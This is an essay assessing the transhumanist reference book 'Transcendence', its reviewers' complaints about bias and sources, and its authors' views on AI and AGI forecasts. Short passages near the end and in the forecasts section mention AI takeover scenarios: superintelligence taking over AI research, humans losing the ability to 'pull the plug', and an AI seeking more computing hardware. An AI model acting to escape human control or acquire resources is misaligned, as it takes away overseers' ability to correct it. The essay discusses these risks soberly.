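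In his June column, *Risk and Precarity Part 1*, Sirius (2023) recalled the futurist Stewart Brand's warning that anyone who wasn't part of the steamroller was part of the road. Many who had been romantic about technology in the 1990s now felt like the road, he wrote, and programmers were panicking about losing their jobs to AI. He had heard that some people in libertarian Silicon Valley were warming to a guaranteed income. This column differs less from his April one than it seems to. In April he had called the replacement of people in boring, robotic jobs a benefit, but one that might need a political struggle.

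That October Sirius interviewed the philosopher Émile Torres, who uses the label TESCREAL for seven ideologies, including transhumanism, and argues that they, along with the profit motive, drive the race to AGI. *Against Contractionism*, a reply in the same magazine, Mindplex, called the label lazy. In *TESCREALism* (2023), Sirius said that talk of trillions of future digital people sounded like "dormroom stoned nerd brainstorms that just never ended". He remembered hearing mostly about longer lives when he edited *h+*. He was kinder to Yudkowsky this time and supposed that Yudkowsky might be selfless, since he had perhaps an even chance of dying in the war he was willing to risk.

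When Sirius defined the singularity for Torres, he said that nobody could predict what would come after it, or even "if we'll be around". His definition therefore allows for human extinction, though he had never managed to be afraid of it. He also allowed that the laboratories might achieve what they hoped to if they could keep working through the bad weather of the next 10 or 20 years, whereas in 2015 he had doubted that they would achieve it this century.

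By 2024, when The Tonearm interviewed him for its podcast (*R.U. Sirius*), Sirius was using GPT and enjoying it. He said that in the hands of artists ChatGPT was "remix culture" rather than theft, though he sympathised with writers and artists who objected to big companies making money from their work. When the interviewer quoted the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff's remark that AI is just another interface to capitalism, Sirius agreed. He said he took a fully dystopian view only of "the entire situation", not of technology.

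### The forecasts a decade later

Cornell's joke about fusion depends on the predicted date for AGI always receding, but since 2015 that date has moved closer. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. *AI 2027* isn't evidence that this will happen, and some of its authors expected it to take longer. But even if the scenario is seven years too early, AGI would still arrive before 2035, when Cornell's 20 years would run out.

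Sirius's doubts about this century look worse, but his qualification has held up better. Machine intelligence has turned out to be unlike human intelligence, and a single comparison between the two is hard to make. The scenario instead compares AI with the best human coders and AI researchers at their own jobs. That comparison is meaningful, and it is enough to judge whether AI can design its own successor.

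Alarm about AI has also spread. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sirius would point out that they are well off, but they are hard to dismiss as the "naysayers" of Cornell's introduction, since their companies are building the technology. Public attention didn't last. By March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* described people who had moved on from extinction to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties.

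The companies kept building in the meantime because a company that slows down alone falls behind. Sirius had recognized this pressure in *AIMania*, where he wrote that the cautious tend to lose to capital and to competition between groups and nations.

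## How did reviewers receive the book, and were their complaints fair?

Most reviewers liked *Transcendence*, and hardly any of them wrote about its entries on AI. Anna Call wrote the most critical full review, for Foreword Reviews, a magazine that covers books from independent publishers. She called the book friendly, fun and "very hard not to like", and thought newcomers of any background would follow its definitions. But she complained that few of its points "are actually argued", and that "torrents of expert agreement and positivism" tend to drown out the rare dissenting views. She could have tolerated the bias alone, but she thought that bias combined with the lack of an index or bibliography limited the book's value for reference. According to a note under the review, the magazine recommends only books that its staff love, so it is unlikely to publish a harsh review.

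Sirius and Cornell write plainly and deserve her praise for the book's clarity, but some of their guests deserve less of it. Pearce, for example, writes "nociception without any phenomenal pain" to mean detecting damage without feeling pain.

### The index and the sources

Call is right about the index. An Ontario library's catalogue record for the electronic edition has the words "no index present", and the contents list on Barnes & Noble doesn't include one either. The book can partly do without an index because its entries are in alphabetical order and many begin with cross-references. The lack matters most when a reader is looking for someone who has no entry, such as Nick Bostrom. Readers of the electronic edition can search for his name, but readers of the paperback have to leaf through it.

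She is only half right about the bibliography. The book has about two pages of "Recommended Reading". Gillespie called it "your bibliography" when he interviewed the authors, and picked out John Markoff's *What the Dormouse Said*, a history of how the 1960s counterculture influenced the personal computer. But the list only helps readers who want to read more, not those who want to check a claim.

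The entry "Artificial Hippocampus" shows why that matters. The hippocampus is the part of the brain that turns short-term memories into long-term ones. Sirius and Cornell describe experiments, announced in 2013, in which neuroscientists recorded the patterns that went with particular memories in mice and monkeys, then reproduced them electrically to make up for damaged cells. They name three universities and DARPA, the American military's research agency, but don't cite a paper. They write that "researchers are predicting" that people could use such devices to replace lost memories in five to ten years. This is the entry's boldest claim, but readers can't tell whether it came from the scientists who ran the experiments or from someone less cautious.

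The Goodreads reviewer Kernel Panic gave the book four stars instead of five in 2018 because its entries had no detailed bibliographies. The novelist D. L. Morrese thought it "more of a dictionary" than an encyclopedia but a pretty good guide to further reading. Both views are reasonable, since the book offers many names to look up but rarely identifies the evidence for a particular statement.

Call gave one example of a misleading passage. In the entry "Nutraceuticals", she wrote, Sirius and Cornell discuss resveratrol, a compound in red wine and chocolate, as though nobody disputed its benefits. Scientists had in fact been arguing about resveratrol for years. In May 2014 Richard Semba and colleagues reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that, among 783 older people in the Chianti region of Italy, those with more resveratrol in their diet did not live longer, though this study may have come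 too late for the main text.

### Did the authors leave room for dissent?

Call's complaint about dissent fits the opening entries well. The first six, from "Abolitionism" to "Aubrey de Grey", quote nine guest speakers, none of whom argues against the idea under discussion. The only real disagreement is in the entry on artificial general intelligence, where experts differ over which milestone AI will reach first. But these are only six of 92 entries, arranged alphabetically, so later ones may be more balanced.

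In her summary, Call attributed to Sirius and Cornell the view that humans "will soon build machines that exceed them in intelligence". Sirius, an agnostic about the singularity, did not hold it. He told Gillespie that many more scientists rejected the idea of smarter-than-human AI than endorsed it, and that he expected AI to end up as a tool. Call may have read carelessly, but a reader who hears at length from enthusiasts, with no one to answer them, will naturally assume that the authors agree with them.

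Most of the scepticism that Sirius and Cornell pointed to was their own. Cornell cited the entry on mind uploading, and elsewhere in their WELL discussion Sirius said that he had been "a bit cynical" about cryonics, the service that Alcor sells. That doubt softened a little before publication. A few months after finishing the main text, he and Cornell added an addendum about a Pittsburgh hospital that planned to put ten patients with gunshot or knife wounds into suspended animation, to give surgeons more time. The plan offers little support for cryonics, because the doctors meant to cool dying patients during emergency treatment, not to freeze dead ones for decades.

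Sirius and Cornell's best defence against the charge of bias is the entry "Criticisms of Transhumanism", which Cornell told Slashdot readers was "relatively lengthy" and online. It is longer than the average entry but takes up less than 2% of the A-to-Z. It doesn't refute Call, who had said only that dissent was rare.

The entry's length doesn't show how much Sirius and Cornell concede to critics. They took some criticisms seriously in interviews and other writing. In his conversation with Gillespie, Cornell granted that people with a certain religious view of human beings have a legitimate objection to changing human beings. He also advised such critics to look at how often people had condemned earlier inventions as unnatural. Sirius, answering questions for the *h+* website in 2014, objected to the assumption that "enhancement is always enhancement", citing the media theorist Marshall McLuhan's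 dictum that our extensions come with amputations. For instance, a phone that stores every number extends its owner's memory, but the owner then forgets the numbers. This criticism is better than most because it applies even when a technology works exactly as promised.

Sirius was less patient with critics who focused on the movement's fringe. On The WELL, he complained about whole articles that treated transhumanism as a "speciescidal nightmare" on the assumption that transhumanists wanted to move everybody into a virtual world.

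Some readers did notice that the book discusses the drawbacks of new technologies. One Goodreads reviewer wrote in May 2015 that it raised issues of safety, ethics, privacy and who would get the technologies, and that it "will leave you uneasy". Kernel Panic went further and said it gave pros and cons "for each controversial topic", but the "Abolitionism" entry does not give both.

Call's complaint that the book argues for few of its points is weaker than her complaint about the lack of dissent. A reference book can report other people's arguments without making its own, but it then needs to include opposing arguments, and the opening entries leave them out.

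### Praise from people who knew the authors

The warmest full review was Prisco's, written for the technology site Hacked and reposted by IEET in January 2015. He called the book a "delicious funcyclopedia" and recommended it as a present for a partner who ignores your geeky pursuits. He also thought it might do more than earlier books to make transhumanist ideas widely known. Lifeboat Foundation's *New Book* (2015), a blog post from the nonprofit that Cornell advised, repeated his praise.

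The other favourable notices were short or are known mainly from short extracts. George Dvorsky of io9 called the book "witty, snide, and incredibly informative" at the start of his interview with Sirius and Cornell on Gizmodo, then moved on to his questions. The bookseller Booktopia quotes David Pescovitz of Boing Boing, who enjoyed the "frequent piss-taking", and Peter Rothman of *h+ Magazine*, who found the book "a fun and easy introduction to transhumanism". These two extracts were chosen to sell the book, so they are poor evidence of what the full reviews said.

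A shopper reading the extracts on Booktopia would take Call's mixed review for two good ones. One extract joins her "wild tour of our possible future" to "friendly, fun, and extremely interesting" and omits every complaint. Another sentence from the same review appears further down the page, credited to the magazine without her name.

Several of these reviewers had ties to the book. Prisco wrote that many of the people it covers were "my friends", and that he nearly always agreed with Sirius. Pescovitz is one of the guest speakers in "Artificial Hippocampus", where he says he is intrigued by the thought of backing up his memory "just in case". Sirius had also written for Boing Boing. Rothman was reviewing a book by two former editors of his own magazine, and much of the material came from that magazine. He had also asked the questions that prompted Sirius's comments on enhancement.

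None of this makes their praise dishonest. The transhumanist community was small in 2015, and the people best able to spot a mistake about transhumanism had often met Sirius or Cornell. Prisco was open about his friendships. But a reviewer who already knows the arguments may not notice when a book skips them, and a friend has little reason to mention the omission. The complaints about balance and sources came from people with no obvious connection to either man.

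Much of the other coverage consisted of interviews, in which Sirius and Cornell could explain what they had meant. Gillespie spoke to them by telephone for an hour, and Techgnosis' *transhumanism today* advertised a podcast conversation with them about techno-libertarianism, Google and the book. Interviews like these publicized their views without testing many of the entries.

### What ordinary readers thought

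Readers without a professional interest were less enthusiastic. On Goodreads, 71 people have rated the book, with an average of about 3.6 stars out of five, and the most common rating is three stars. The average is respectable, but 71 ratings are few for a book that Prisco hoped would make transhumanism widely known.

The novelist Thomm Quackenbush, who got a free copy from the publisher, gave the book three stars. He found it neither objective nor thorough enough to be an encyclopedia. He compared it to an appetiser platter at a hipster restaurant, which he enjoyed because he had already eaten "a few dozen proper meals" on the subject. He expected newcomers to turn away "confused and frustrated". Call had predicted the opposite, and the other Goodreads reviews support her. Morrese had started with only a vague idea of transhumanism and now knew "a bit more", and Kernel Panic was pleased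 to have learned what a Hayflick limit is (the number of times a normal human cell can divide). However, readers who gave up in confusion are less likely to have written a review.

Quackenbush and Call both thought the book resembled a website, and a commenter on Slashdot said he had got far more from browsing Wikipedia. This comparison is a more serious criticism than any complaint about the title, because by 2015 anyone could read a longer article on almost any of the book's topics for free, usually with references. But the book also has Sirius's account of listening to gloomy post-punk in the back of de Grey's car, which Wikipedia couldn't offer.

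The Slashdot commenter had hoped for practical ways to improve his life, but found "very thin treatments of many subjects", exaggerated accounts of medical advances and few leads to follow. Another reader replied that the book was an overview, not a how-to guide, and that nobody could cover more than 90 topics in depth in 288 pages. That answers the complaint about practical advice but only partly answers the one about thinness, since Sirius and Cornell chose how many topics to include.

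Sirius's conversation with Gillespie gives some support to the charge of exaggeration. When asked whether the organ printing discussed in the book was already happening, Sirius mentioned a two-year-old girl, born without a windpipe, who had received one built with her own stem cells. He was evidently describing Hannah Warren, who had the operation in April 2013, but he didn't mention that she died that July. This is the kind of mistake the commenter had in mind, though one remark in an interview doesn't prove that the book makes it too.

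The same commenter said the book left out important subjects, "like the 19th Century Russian Cosmism movement". He was wrong about cosmism. Another reader pointed him to page 52, and Cornell wrote that he didn't know how anyone could have missed it, since the entries are in alphabetical order.

The commenter may still have been partly right. Russian cosmism began with thinkers such as Nikolai Fedorov, who wanted science to resurrect the dead. The passage Prisco quotes from the entry describes something more recent and much more relaxed, "a sort of philosophically laid-back version of transhumanism" that leaves people free to prefer any theory of the universe. The rest of the three-page entry may well cover Fedorov, but a page number alone doesn't settle the complaint. Cornell invited readers to report errors and omissions so that he and Sirius could correct them in a second edition, "which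 we hope will happen".

### The AI entries that reviewers passed over

Call, Prisco and Dvorsky didn't discuss the entry on friendly AI or ask whether two pages were enough. Prisco referred to the subject only once, citing scientists who "worry about the dangers of superintelligence" as a sign that the book's topics were becoming mainstream. Dvorsky asked Sirius and Cornell about superintelligence, but as a story in the news. Gillespie mentioned a "robot apocalypse" alongside runaway nanobots, then asked whether transhumanism was dehumanising. Rothman knew the field, having told *h+* readers in *Editor's Blog Review* that the views in another introductory book, James Miller's *Singularity Rising*, would be familiar from Yudkowsky's followers and institute.

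Jon Lebkowsky, who led the WELL discussion, pressed Sirius and Cornell harder than the reviewers had. He suggested that the more realistic danger was that people would build a world only artificial intelligences could manage, then lose the ability to "pull the plug". He wasn't worried about machines that wake up and decide people are irrelevant, which he thought was a new version of the old golem legend.

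Cornell replied that he was "not too worried" about machines exterminating humanity. He thought they would need people for maintenance for the foreseeable future, and he had a hard time imagining a motive for it. He added that their minds would not be fully human, so people should be careful about how much control they handed over. That last point is sensible and partly answers Lebkowsky's. But the AI in Yudkowsky's Riemann story does have a motive, because it needs more computing hardware.

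Sirius thought the fragility of existing systems might be a good reason to put powerful AIs in charge of strengthening them. When Lebkowsky asked what that would look like, Sirius suggested that an AI could generate endless encrypted codes to protect personal data. He admitted that the details were "beyond my pay grade" and turned the conversation to the book.

Later assessments are scarce, and the book doesn't seem to have attracted much academic attention. Even Eloff's *Leary, Mondo2000, and TESCREAL*, an essay on Sirius's own *Mondo 2000* website, doesn't mention it. Eloff traces the beliefs of today's technology billionaires back through *Wired* and *Mondo 2000* to Timothy Leary's prison writings of the 1970s. He considers Leary's dreams of space migration and endless life harmless, "perhaps even vital", in a sixteen-year-old, but not in a billionaire with the power to impose them on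 everyone else. He cites an earlier Sirius book, the 1992 *Mondo* guide, as a forerunner.
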